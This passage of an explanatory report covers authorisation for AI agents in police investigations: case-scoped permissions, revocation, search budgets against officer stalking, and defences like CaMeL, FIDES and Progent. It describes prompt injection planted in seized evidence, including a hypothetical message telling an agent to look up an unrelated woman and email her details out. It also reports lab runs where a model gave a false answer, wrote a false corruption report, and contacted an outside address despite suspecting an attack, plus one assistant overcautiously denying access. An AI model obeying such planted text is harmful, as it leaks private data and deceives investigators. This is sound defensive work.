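This rule limits the damage a single mistake can do. If an administrator accidentally gives the agent access to all 100,000 records, the case's scope still restricts it to at most 60. With a shared service account, the same mistake would expose every record to every detective who uses the agent.

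NIST's draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asks how an organisation can establish least privilege for an agent when it cannot fully predict what the agent will need to do. The intersection rule also partly answers this question. A force needs to define the boundaries of the case, but it does not need to predict each step the agent will choose within them. If the van leads to a fourth burglary, the detective can ask for a wider scope.

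But the rule applies to each request separately, and requests that are harmless individually can together reveal sensitive information. Booth and colleagues also ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent combines, and whether the user has authority to see the combined answer. In the burglary case, the detective may be entitled to see every plate read the agent retrieves, but the full set reveals where the van's keeper spends his nights. Preventing that requires limits on the searches themselves.

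NIST has not settled these questions. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports over 600 formal responses to the concept paper. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is considering a demonstration that could lead to a practice guide, but *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still lists the project as soliciting comments. The proposed examples cover office work, computer security and software development, so a finished guide might include little about police records.

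### When the detective leaves the case

At 10:04, while the agent is searching plate reads, a sergeant moves the detective to a robbery inquiry. She no longer has authority to work on the burglaries, so the intersection is empty and the agent's next request should fail.

If the policy check examines only the token, the agent can keep working until 10:15, long enough for 660 more queries at one per second. If the check also looks up the detective's assignment at each call, it will refuse the first request after the sergeant records the transfer. The lookup makes each call slightly slower and means the agent stops if the case-management system goes down, but those seem like acceptable drawbacks for police records.

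The force can also revoke the token, cancelling it before it expires. But cancelling the detective's own token may not be enough. Jones and colleagues explain that the exchange does not create a tight link between the original token and the new one. Their standard allows systems to pass on a cancellation but does not require it. The authorisation server therefore needs to keep a list of the tokens that came from each sign-in, and every system that accepts those tokens needs a way to detect that they are no longer valid.

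Fast revocation has industry support. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a summary of responses to a separate NIST request, lists companies including Okta, Twilio and Cloudflare as supporters of unique credentials for agents and "machine-speed revocation". Some of these companies sell identity services, so they have a commercial interest in such measures.

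*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking an agent's authority against the same organisational record used for human staff, and confirming that the record is up to date each time a system relies on it. For police, this would mean one assignment list for detectives and their agents. Someone would still have to update the list. If a sergeant tells a detective about a transfer on Tuesday but doesn't enter it until Thursday, every check in between will use the old assignment.

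Revocation also leaves the agent with whatever it has already retrieved. The plate reads it found before 10:04 are still in the model's input, and the detective could ask about them without another search. The harness should close the session, save the work to the case file and remove the detective's access to it. Her replacement has to sign in and start a new delegation, because the old token names the original detective. Any preservation request the agent had drafted would stay unsent until the new detective had read it.

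### Passing part of the job to a sub-agent

Some agents can start other agents to handle parts of a task. Suppose the burglary agent creates a sub-agent to compare the plate reads near the second address. The sub-agent needs one night's reads from a few streets, but not the seized phone or the burglary reports.

The force can apply the same rule to the sub-agent. Its permission should be the intersection of the first agent's effective permission, the sub-agent's own rights and the scope of the smaller task. Its token should expire no later than the first agent's.

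RFC 8693 supports narrower tokens for this purpose but does not guarantee them. A token can list the whole chain of delegation, with the sub-agent as the current actor and the burglary agent before it. But RFC 8693 requires the receiving system to ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request, because they are listed only for information.

This could create another confused deputy. For example, the burglary agent, which may read only one seized phone, might pass a job with a broad token to a specialist sub-agent that may read them all. The phone system would check the sub-agent's rights and the token's wording, both of which would allow access to phones from other cases, so the burglary agent's narrower limit would have no effect. To prevent this, the authorisation server has to work out which permissions the two agents share before it issues the sub-agent's token, and limit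 the token to those.

South and colleagues suggest that the second agent should state the limits as it understands them in a structured form, for either the user or the first agent to approve. In their example, an accounting agent replies that it will have read-only access to two columns of a transactions dataset. This gives a person something precise to inspect. Approval by the first agent would protect much less, because both agents could have misread the same instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say agents should not start unapproved delegations without an expiry timer and a record of who granted what to whom.

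Forces may also have trouble getting different products to work together. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual's draft for a possible internet standard, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing specifications contain useful building blocks but no consistent way to represent delegation relationships across several kinds of token. A force that buys its agent from one company and its records system from another should test whether the limits on the agent's authority still apply after each handover.

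### "A user, but not a process"

In version 6.1 of the FBI's CJIS policy, the training rule, which the California Department of Justice reproduces in its July bulletin, defines a general user as "a user, but not a process, who is authorized to use an information system". In computing, a process is a running program, so an AI agent does not appear to qualify as a general user under this rule.

A department therefore cannot meet the training requirement by putting the policy into an agent's prompt. The detective still needs training in subjects such as proper use of the data and personally identifiable information, even if the agent runs every search. This supports keeping responsibility with people instead of treating the agent as an independent member of staff.

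However, the definition does not settle which person or organisation is responsible. A wrongful search could be the fault of the detective who requested it, the administrator who set the permissions or the vendor whose harness failed to enforce them. South and colleagues discuss a case in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its website chatbot. The airline lost because the chatbot was part of its own digital infrastructure. The case was a customer dispute rather than a police matter, but it suggests that an organisation will struggle to avoid responsibility by blaming its software.

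The definition does not prohibit a shared service account or require each agent to have its own identity. It also should not be read as a ban on software using the data, because the policy's least-privilege control covers programs acting for users, which would make little sense if programs could have no access. Rules on account management and identification are in separate parts of the policy, so an administrator choosing between the three designs should start with those.

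The training rule next defines a privileged user as one with authority to perform security functions that general users may not. This definition omits the words "but not a process", so a vendor could argue that software is eligible for the more powerful role. The FBI seems unlikely to have intended this, since the rule is about training and the California bulletin describes the change as linking training topics to specific controls.

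## Limits on database searches

A policy check can limit an agent's searches to the scope of a case only if it receives information about what the case covers and why the detective wants each search. A valid login provides neither, and officers have often used valid logins for private reasons.

### Valid access, private purposes

The Associated Press's 2016 investigation *Across US, Police Officers Abuse Confidential Databases* counted more than 325 cases between 2013 and 2015 in which US police staff resigned or were fired or suspended after misusing databases. At least 250 more cases ended in reprimands or other lesser penalties. Officers had looked up romantic partners, neighbours, business associates and journalists. The count covered only state agencies and about three dozen large departments, some of which had no usable records, so the true number was certainly higher. It was still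 tiny compared with the millions of searches that police ran properly every day.

Improper searches are hard to detect because they look like proper ones. A database administrator with the Illinois State Police told the Associated Press that if an agency made 10,000 queries in a month, her office could not tell which were made for improper reasons unless someone complained. A 2013 audit in Minnesota found that more than half of the 11,000 law enforcement staff who used a state driver database had made searches that looked questionable.

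Misuse is more serious with plate readers, which record where people have been. In *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*, Ingraham (2026) cites dozens of reported US cases of such stalking in recent years. Ingraham writes for the Institute for Justice, an advocacy group. In the recent cases that follow, the officers had been charged but not convicted when the reports appeared.

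Urban Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Cop Used Flock Cameras to Track Romantic Partner* (2026) describes an officer who allegedly searched for his girlfriend's plate 124 times and her former partner's 55 times. He entered "investigation" as the reason for every search. KSL's *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system* reports that investigators in Shively, Kentucky, counted 2,048 searches by an officer for two vehicles registered to the mother of his child, including 241 while she had a protection order against him. He entered a drug investigation as the reason, but officials say she was not the subject of one. ABC News' *Officer allegedly used Flock license plate cameras to track boyfriend's ex-wife* (2026) reports a similar arrest in North Carolina.

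In Katy, Texas, prosecutors charged a former officer with using Flock license plate cameras to follow his ex-wife. He has pleaded not guilty, according to KETR's *Former Katy officer faces charges after allegedly using Flock cameras* (2026). The department has since limited plate searches to officers with an investigative role and added regular audits, according to FOX 26's *Former Katy police officer charged with stalking, misuse of official information*. Fewer people can now misuse the system, but a detective with a personal motive would still have access.

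A permission system that checks only whether an officer may search plates would have approved all of these searches. The department also needs checks that compare each search with a case.

### One search, check by check

Suppose a county's cameras record one million license plate reads a day and the county keeps them for 30 days, the period Urban Milwaukee reports for the Flock database. If the detective asks the agent for vehicles linked to the three burglaries, without limits on the search, the agent can look through all 30 million reads.

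She needs far fewer reads. Suppose she knows the time of each burglary to within half an hour, and the cameras near each address produce 2 per cent of the county's reads. Each window covers about 417 reads (1,000,000 ÷ 48 × 0.02), and the three together cover about 1,250, or one read in every 24,000. This assumes even traffic all day, but a window at 3 a.m. would contain fewer reads.

The policy check could apply these limits to each of the three searches:

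| Check | Setting | Example of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Case and purpose | An open case assigned to the detective, with the purpose "identify a vehicle" | A search under a closed case |
| Tool | Plate search by place and time | Following one plate across the county |
| Fields | Plate, time and camera | Photographs of people in the car |
| Rows | All reads except protected plates | Reads of undercover police cars |
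| Time and area | Half an hour at the cameras near that address | The same cameras for a whole week |
| Result cap | 1,000 reads per search | A search that matches 8,000 reads |
| Case budget | 5,000 reads for the whole case | A search that would take the total past 5,000 |

The policy check can apply the first five limits before the search runs. For the last two, the database has to count the matching reads first. If there are too many, it should refuse the search and report the number so that the agent can narrow its request. Returning the first 1,000 without a warning would be worse, because the van might be among the reads left out and the agent would then report no match.

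A result cap cannot replace the limits on time and area, because a short answer can draw on a great deal of data. The question "Which car is parked outside this clinic most often?" has a one-line answer, but finding it requires searching a month of plate reads.

Even the narrow search can point to the wrong person. Suppose 200,000 vehicles use the county's roads and each window records 417 of them at random. About 2.6 vehicles would appear in two of the three windows by chance (3 × 417² ÷ 200,000). The real number would probably be higher because commuters and delivery drivers repeat their routes. The grey van, which the agent found near two of the three addresses, is worth a closer look, but the match alone is weak grounds for stopping it.

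*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, divides least privilege in a similar way. It calls for limiting which tools the agent can see, allowing a tool call only when the current step needs it, and limiting the call's arguments (the values the agent fills in, such as a start time), the data that comes back, and the authority that passes to a sub-agent.

The product a department buys may not do all this. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common software frameworks for building agents and found that they control which tools an agent has but do not, by default, authorise each call. The model is unlikely to make up for this. According to *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), agents frequently choose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do.

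### Search forms and free queries

A fixed search form gives the agent a few boxes to fill in, such as cameras, start time and end time. With a free query, the agent writes its own request in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. This lets it answer questions nobody planned for, such as which vehicles passed two of the addresses within ten minutes of each other. But it also lets the agent combine tables and retrieve any column its account can read.

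Outside policing, the software consultancy Evil Martians let its internal assistant query a company database using SQL. Platonov and Turner (2026) explain in *Access control for AI agents on Rails* that the software accepted only queries that read data and capped results at 500 rows. The company later added staff peer reviews to the same database, and its chief executive asked whether the assistant could reveal them.

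The team tested this on demonstration data by asking for active review assignments, including feedback and scores. The assistant returned both, along with a column of reviewers' names that the team had not requested. No attacker or hidden instruction was involved. The company's ordinary permission rules were working, but the assistant became a confused deputy because its SQL tool bypassed them and queried the database directly.

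Read-only access had protected the data only from changes. Most of the harm in the stalking cases came from reading data, so a vendor's claim that its agent is "read-only" should not reassure police very much.

Platonov and Turner's team considered removing SQL altogether, but that would have made the assistant much less useful. They also rejected software that would add missing limits to each query, because privacy would then depend on a query rewriter they had built themselves. In the design they chose, the assistant can write SQL only for tables that every employee may see in full. For more sensitive data, it must use a restricted tool that accepts simple filters and returns only approved columns from rows the employee may see. The assistant cannot access tables that nobody has classified.

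The separate limits on rows and columns matter because permission to see a record doesn't always cover everything in it. An employee may know that she has a colleague to review without being allowed to read the scores. Similarly, a detective may need to know that a burglary victim reported an earlier crime, but not the medical details in that report.

When the team repeated the test, the restricted tool returned dates and names without scores or feedback. After the fix, however, questions that mixed sensitive and ordinary data took more steps, and the assistant became too cautious. When asked for "all reviews in the company", it said it had no way to see them, even though the employee could see some. The developers corrected this without changing the access rules, by explaining in the prompt that "all" meant everything visible to that employee. This is one company's account of its own system,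 tested on its own data, but the fault it describes could occur in any database that an agent can query directly.

A police force could divide its data the same way. The agent could write its own queries about camera locations or monthly burglary totals, and use fixed forms for plate reads, people and case reports. An analyst would then have to write the queries for some unusual questions about people, which seems a reasonable tradeoff.

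### Written rules for tool calls

A force also needs to write these limits in a form that ordinary software can apply. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) propose a policy language for this in *Progent*. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments. A rule for the second burglary might allow a plate search only if the camera is on a list of six, the start time is 21:00 or later and the end time is 21:30 or earlier. Progent applies "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, it gives the agent a reason so that the agent can try something else.

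Writing such rules for every request would take too long, so Progent has a language model draft them from the user's request. The model may propose changes as the agent learns more. A separate program, called an SMT solver, then works out whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one did not. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a change to policy P′ is a narrowing when:

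A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. Progent automatically applies changes that narrow the policy, but any change that expands it needs approval. Removing the cameras at the first address once the agent had finished there would narrow the policy. Adding a search for the van's registered keeper would expand it and so need approval, whether the search was prompted by honest reasoning or a planted message.

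Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated tasks in which attackers had planted instructions in the material the agent read. The first, AgentDojo, covers banking, workplace chat, travel booking and office work. The second, Agent Security Bench (ASB), has ten scenarios and five kinds of attack.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded without Progent | Attacks that succeeded with Progent |
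|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |

Both the agent and the rule-writing model were versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, the success rate of AgentDojo attacks fell from 6.8 to 0.5 per cent. In these tests, the system approved every expansion to represent a careless user. With human review, the AgentDojo rate fell to zero, but this assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, and a tired detective might do worse. Only 6 per cent of policy changes needed approval.

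Shi and colleagues report that agents using Progent completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without it, with a marginal drop for some models. A cruder defence that restricted which tools agents could use, but not the arguments passed to them, let more attacks through and reduced task completion more. This supports limiting the times and cameras in a plate search instead of just switching the tool on or off, although none of the tests involved police records.

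Progent's main weakness for police work is that it assumes an honest user. If an officer asks where his former partner's car has been, the model will draft rules that allow the search. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct rules, that people often make mistakes when writing rules by hand, and that hostile text may loosen the rules during an update. The approval step prevents such loosening only if the approver checks the change carefully. To limit misuse by officers, police could again copy details from the case-management system and add fixed rules that no request can override. Progent lets both the organisation and the user set fixed rules, in order of priority.

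*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the permissions that online services already offer. The agent submits its plan, and MiniScope looks for a set of permissions that covers every call in it. To keep access narrow, it counts the calls each permission allows and looks for the set with the lowest total. It then asks the user to approve any new permissions. The calculation is useful because permissions overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 possible calls are allowed by more than one permission.

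Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on made-up requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. They also asked language models to do MiniScope's job of choosing the smallest permissions. The best commercial models matched MiniScope's answer 70 to 83 per cent of the time, and open models 20 to 34 per cent. MiniScope added 1 to 6 per cent to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18 and 60 per cent of requests, depending on how cautious they were. The main evaluation did not measure how many attacks MiniScope stopped or how many tasks agents completed, so its results cannot be compared with Progent's.

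MiniScope is also less suited to plate searches, because it does not limit arguments within a permission. An agent with permission to "read plate data" can search half an hour of data or the full 30 days. Zhu and colleagues chose broad permissions to spare users constant prompts, and they suggest finer limits as an extension. Like Progent, MiniScope is designed on the assumption that the user is trustworthy.

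There may also be more than one smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether their answer is unique. A police search of half an hour's records near an address reveals where hundreds of drivers were for a moment, while a search of a month's records for one plate reveals a single driver's routine. Neither search contains the other, so somebody must decide how to weigh them before anyone can calculate which is less intrusive.

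Newer systems apply similar limits elsewhere. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 "skills", packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do, and confirmed that 6,590 could take actions beyond the user's task. Its restrictions cut such actions by 88.56 per cent in tests. AgenTRIM, described in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, filters the available tools at each step. PAuth derives limits from a plain-language description of the task. *ToolMinimize* (2026) removes unnecessary personal data from tool calls, which could stop the burglary agent from sending a victim's name to a mapping service that needs only an address. Its evaluation used 90 scenarios and simulated the behaviour of four models instead of running them.

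### When permitted searches add up

An agent could follow all these rules on every search and still build a detailed picture of someone's life. If the only limit were that each search could cover no more than half an hour, an agent could track one car for 30 days by making 1,440 searches. At one search a second, this would take 24 minutes. Investigators in Shively counted 2,048 searches that an officer had made over several months. At that rate, an agent could make the same number in about 34 minutes.

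*CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call from enforcing least privilege over a whole task. The second requires the policy check to track what the agent has already received. A department can do this with a budget, a running total that each search draws on. The idea is older than AI agents. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites a 2013 paper by Salim, Reid and colleagues on "budget-aware role based access control".

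In the burglary case, the first three searches use 1,250 of the 5,000 reads, leaving 3,750 for later leads. This budget would stop an agent from searching the county's traffic indiscriminately, but it would hardly restrict a stalker. The Milwaukee officer searched for one plate 55 times over about two months, which would have used only 550 reads if each search had returned ten. The department therefore also needs a limit on searches for any one plate. If a supervisor had to approve any searches beyond the fifth, the officer's sixth would have been refused without that approval.

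The way the software keeps count matters too:

- The plate total should cover all of an officer's cases. Otherwise she could get five more searches by entering a different case number.
- Sub-agents should share the case budget, and the software should reserve the reads before each search starts. If two sub-agents both see 1,000 reads remaining and spend them at the same moment, the case goes 1,000 over.
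- Searches that find nothing should count. Learning that a car was not at home on Tuesday night can be just as revealing as a sighting.

Combining results from several databases can also reveal more than any one of them does. Plate reads might show that the van leaves a street every Friday evening and returns on Sunday. The police records system gives the keeper's name and address, and the suspect's phone contains a message about who lives with him. Each search might be justified, but anyone who sees the summary can work out when his partner is home alone. Removing the name from the plate data would not help much, since the agent can find it with one more search.

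*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies a related problem in organisations with several agents, whose separate permissions may combine across departments. It proposes finding risky combinations at the design stage. A police force could do this by listing which databases identify people, which show their movements and which reveal their relationships. The policy check could then let the agent consult two of these three kinds of database about a person who is not a suspect, and require approval for the third.

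The search budgets here are invented. A force would have to set its own based on how many searches its past investigations needed, and a murder inquiry would need a larger budget than a burglary inquiry.

### False purposes and missed leads

Asking officers to type a reason for a search does little to stop a dishonest one. The Milwaukee officer allegedly typed one vague word, and the Shively officer allegedly gave a specific but false reason. According to the Associated Press, Florida makes users of its driver database select a reason before they search. This prevents vague answers, but an officer can still select a false reason.

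A case number is harder to fake if software checks it against the case-management system. The policy check can compare a search by place and time with the address and date of the crime. For a search by plate, it can require that the plate already appear in the case, in a report or in the result of an earlier approved search. A search for the grey van's plate would pass because the agent found the van near two burglaries. The searches for the Shively woman's cars should have failed because no drug case mentioned her.

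An officer could still invent a case or add a plate to a real one, though a supervisor or auditor might find the false record. But the supervisor may be the one misusing the database. Attack of the Fanboy's *A Georgia police chief allegedly tracked his ex-girlfriend's license plate 600 times*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation, describes a chief who died before trial after state agents arrested him in November 2025. If a chief can approve his own exceptions, someone outside the department needs to review them.

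These checks also depend on knowing who is making the request. In Savannah, Georgia, an audit found nearly 1,000 Flock searches under an officer's account, and she and her husband said he had made them, according to the trade site Police1. Officers can also bypass the agent's limits if the plate reader's own website lets them search without those limits.

The head of Delaware's criminal justice information system told the Associated Press that no system could stop an officer from looking up his ex-wife's new boyfriend, because the boyfriend might come into contact with the police. Her objection is reasonable for patrol work, where an officer may need to check any car he stops and has no case number to give. An investigative AI agent is easier to restrict because its work starts with a recorded crime.

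But narrow limits can also make a search miss the offender. If the second householder left at 8 a.m. and came home to a broken window at 6 p.m., a half-hour search is likely to miss the burglar. Searching all ten hours at the cameras near that address would cover about 8,333 reads. Adding the other two half-hour searches would bring the total to about 9,167, well over the case budget but still only one read in about 3,300. The detective should be able to get such a search approved quickly by citing the householder's statement. In an emergency such as a kidnapping, the system could allow the search at once and have a supervisor review it afterwards.

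Other leads would fall outside any reasonable window. The burglar may have driven past the houses a week earlier to choose them, or parked beyond the nearest cameras. The agent should therefore report what it did not search, so that the detective does not take an empty result to mean that the database contains no match.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that developers should judge such controls by the attacks they stop, how often they refuse legitimate requests, and how much work they create for users. A force could measure the refusals by rerunning the searches from solved burglaries under its proposed limits and counting how often the limits would have blocked the record that identified the burglar. The limits might be acceptable if this happened in one case out of 50, but if it happened in 15 of the 50, detectives would soon find a way around them.

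## Protection against instructions hidden in evidence

Tying each search to a case limits what an attacker can do through the agent, but the agent still has to read what the attacker wrote. Suppose a saved message on the seized phone contains an instruction for any AI system that reads it to look up a woman unconnected to the burglaries and email the result to an outside address. The policy check should refuse the search, since she does not appear in the case. But the message could instead contain an instruction to send the burglary victims' statements, which the agent is allowed to read.

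A department needs to prevent instructions hidden in evidence from controlling what the agent does. Developers can train models and build filters to recognise planted instructions, or keep the evidence away from the model that plans the work. They can also track where each piece of data came from, so that untrusted data cannot determine a sensitive action.

### Why investigations are exposed

Unlike an office worker, a detective cannot ignore a suspicious message, because it may be the best evidence in the case. The suspect wrote much of what is on their phone, and strangers wrote most of the rest, including the saved web pages. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* that digital evidence is by definition under the attacker's control, and that examiners have to read it closely anyway.

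The detective may not notice the planted text even if she looks at the same file. She can't see white text on a white page, but a model that receives only the extracted words still reads it. Breitinger and colleagues call this a "perception gap". They also point out that a commercial forensic product gives every customer the same built-in prompts, so a suspect who obtains a copy could test planted text on it before the police seize his phone.

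Researchers tried three attacks in a laboratory, using made-up disk images and Autopsy, a forensic program, connected to a small language model. In one, the disk held two photographs of rhinoceroses and a plain-text note that described them as photographs of triceratopses. When the examiner asked whether there were any rhinoceros pictures, the model answered no and cited the note. Another note led the model to save a false report of disk corruption in the examiner's working folder. In the third attack, the model contacted an outside web address, which could have alerted the suspect. The model had written in its reasoning that the note might be an attack, but it made the request anyway.

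Each of these results comes from a single run. The attacks that wrote a file and contacted the web needed extra tools that the examiner had connected and approved. In other runs, the model often did not open the note, and larger models followed its instructions less often. The experiments show that such attacks can work on a plausible set-up, but not how often a police force should expect them.

### Training and filters

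Developers can train a model to treat whatever its tools return as data rather than instructions. They can also mark untrusted text before the model reads it, or run a separate filter that looks for planted instructions. These methods require few resources and are often effective. Breitinger and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which marking untrusted text cut successful attacks from over 50 per cent to below 2 per cent. However, the marking method's designers warned that an attacker who learned the scheme could imitate it.

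Filters that pass fixed tests have failed against attackers who adapt. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites adaptive attacks that got past twelve recent defences.

Even a very good filter would leave a police force exposed, because the suspect can plant as many messages as he likes. If a filter catches 99 per cent of planted messages and he saves 100 differently worded ones, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one gets through (1 − 0.99^100, assuming the misses are independent). False alarms also create work, because the detective can't simply discard flagged evidence. If the filter wrongly flags 1 per cent of the phone's 40,000 messages, she has to read 400 herself.

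Filters are still worth having as an extra layer, but the department needs other defences against the planted text that gets past them.

### CaMeL, step by step

In 2023, Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A planning model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A reading model receives the untrusted text but has no tools. It stores its output under a label, which the planning model can use without receiving the contents. Ordinary software fills in the contents when a tool runs.

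Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues found in this design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in the notes of their last meeting. An attacker who can alter the notes cannot add a step to the plan, but he can replace Bob's address with his own. The assistant then follows the plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

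Debenedetti and colleagues' own system, CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. The idea is close to Hardy's, since permission depends on a tag attached to the data. In the case of the seized phone, suppose the detective asks for any number plates mentioned in that week's messages, the registered keepers of those vehicles, and a summary by email.

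1. The planning model turns her request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the messages, extracts the plates, looks up the keepers and emails the summary to her. Nothing from the phone has reached the planning model.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the messages and tags them as coming from the seized phone.
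3. The interpreter gives the messages to the reading model and accepts only a list of number plates in return. The planted message can mislead the reading model, but that model has no tools. Suppose it adds the woman's plate to the list. The whole list keeps the phone's tag, because it came from the messages.
4. Before each keeper search, the interpreter checks the plate against the force's rules. One rule says that a plate from the phone must also appear in a burglary report or an approved plate search. The grey van's plate passes. The woman's plate does not, so the interpreter refuses the search.
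5. The interpreter sends the summary to the address on the detective's police account. The planted message cannot change that address, because the program never takes a recipient from the phone.

At step 4, the system blocks the search for the woman. The planted request to send her details elsewhere never becomes a tool call, because the program has no step that sends them.

The force has to write the rule in step 4 itself, in a policy language similar to those used to search databases. Willison worries about this because people find security rules hard to write and may start approving every exception without reading it.

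Tags on the data going into a tool are not always enough. For example, the program might alert patrols if a message on the phone mentions a van. The alert might contain only a trustworthy description from a police report, but the message would still determine whether officers received it. CaMeL has a strict mode that also tracks this kind of influence.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a paper from the company SentinelAI, describes other limitations. CaMeL trusts the user's request, so if a detective pasted a message from the phone into her instructions, the agent could follow instructions planted in that message. Running two models also takes longer and costs more. The pattern of an agent's actions can also reveal secrets. For example, if the agent calls an outside mapping service once for each witness's address, the mapping company can count the witnesses.

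### FIDES and the design patterns

CaMeL fixes its program at the start, whereas FIDES lets the planning model choose each step as it goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, designed it at Microsoft. Each piece of data has a label recording whether it is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people who could read both may read it:

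readers(summary) = readers(report) ∩ readers(medical note)

If the detective, her sergeant and a prosecutor may read the burglary report, but only the detective and sergeant may read the victim's medical note, a summary of both cannot go to the prosecutor. This restriction addresses part of the problem NIST raised about combined data.

FIDES also hides untrusted text behind labels. If the planning model reads that text directly, the whole conversation becomes untrusted and the policy check blocks sensitive actions from then on. The planning model can instead send a separate reading model a narrow query, such as whether any message mentions a van. A yes-or-no answer leaves little room for a planted instruction, so the rules may let the agent act on the answer.

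A yes-or-no answer can still be wrong, and twenty of them are enough to pick out one record from about a million (2^20). A force would therefore want to limit how many yes-or-no questions an agent can use to choose a search.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

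| Pattern | How it could work on the burglary case | What planted text could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The agent picks from a fixed list of searches and never receives the results | Nothing through the results, but the agent cannot follow up a lead |
| Plan then execute | The agent fixes its tool calls before reading the phone | Change what goes into those calls, such as the wording of a summary |
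| Map-reduce | A separate model call checks each message for a vehicle and answers yes or no | Get its own message marked wrongly |
| Dual model | One model plans and another reads | Corrupt a value that the plan later uses |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change values or wording, unless a rule on their origin prevents it |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the detective's request, including any text she pasted, before the model writes its answer | Influence any step before the removal |

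Map-reduce suits a phone with 40,000 messages because it processes each message separately, so a planted message cannot affect how the agent handles the others. But the agent may miss a conversation that only makes sense as a whole. If one message mentions a van and the next says "bring it tonight", a model that reads only the second message cannot determine what "it" refers to.

A force can also take tools away from the agent before it reads anything untrusted. Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that, under certain assumptions, planted text then cannot leak anything the original plan would not have revealed. The burglary agent could finish its plate searches, lose its search and email tools, and only then open the phone. Removing the tools after it opens the phone would be too late, because the model might already have acted on the message. The drawback is that the agent could not look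 up a plate it found on the phone.

The proof assumes that the system fixes its plan in advance and that each planted instruction triggers a single tool call. It does not cover an agent whose model chooses every call, which is how the burglary agent normally works. Private data can also leak through a step already in the plan. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) gives the example of EchoLeak, an attack in which the web address of an image carried the data out. Besides having any limits on its network access, a police agent should therefore show its summaries as plain text and not load images or links from them.

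### How the defences performed in tests

Many researchers compare these defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks that Shi and colleagues used to test Progent. The original version, described in *AgentDojo* (2024), had 97 tasks and 629 security tests that pair these tasks with planted instructions. Software checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker succeeded. AgentDojo's designers acknowledged that their attacks were relatively simple.

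Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. They counted successful attacks by hand after finding that AgentDojo had scored some harmless or blocked actions as successes. The completion rates are for runs without an attack.

| Set-up | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Workplace chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
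| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with policy checks on. The checks also stopped the attacks against the ordinary agent, but they made it nearly useless for workplace chat. Hiding untrusted text let FIDES complete more tasks under much the same rules. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, it completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41 per cent. These tests did not include the yes-or-no questions.

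Newer models resist the old attacks much better. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) independently tested several defences in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. They ran 935 of AgentDojo's planted instructions against GPT-5.2, and only 0.2 per cent succeeded, even without any added defence. They then tried 108 attacks that disguised false data as trusted details, such as a message sender's name, instead of giving instructions.

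| Defence | False-data attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None beyond the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Input filter (Llama Prompt Guard 2) | 50.0% |
| Plan then execute (IsolateGPT) | 40.7% |
| CaMeL's two models without its policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL in normal mode | 23.1% |
| Progent's rules for tool calls | 22.2% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | 0% |

The filter missed all 108 attacks because it looks for instructions, and these attacks contained none. Separating the two models roughly halved the attacks' success rate. Data tracking should have helped more in CaMeL's normal mode, but Choi and colleagues found that a software fault dropped the tags when the reading model extracted a value. A police force that buys such a system should check that every step preserves the tags.

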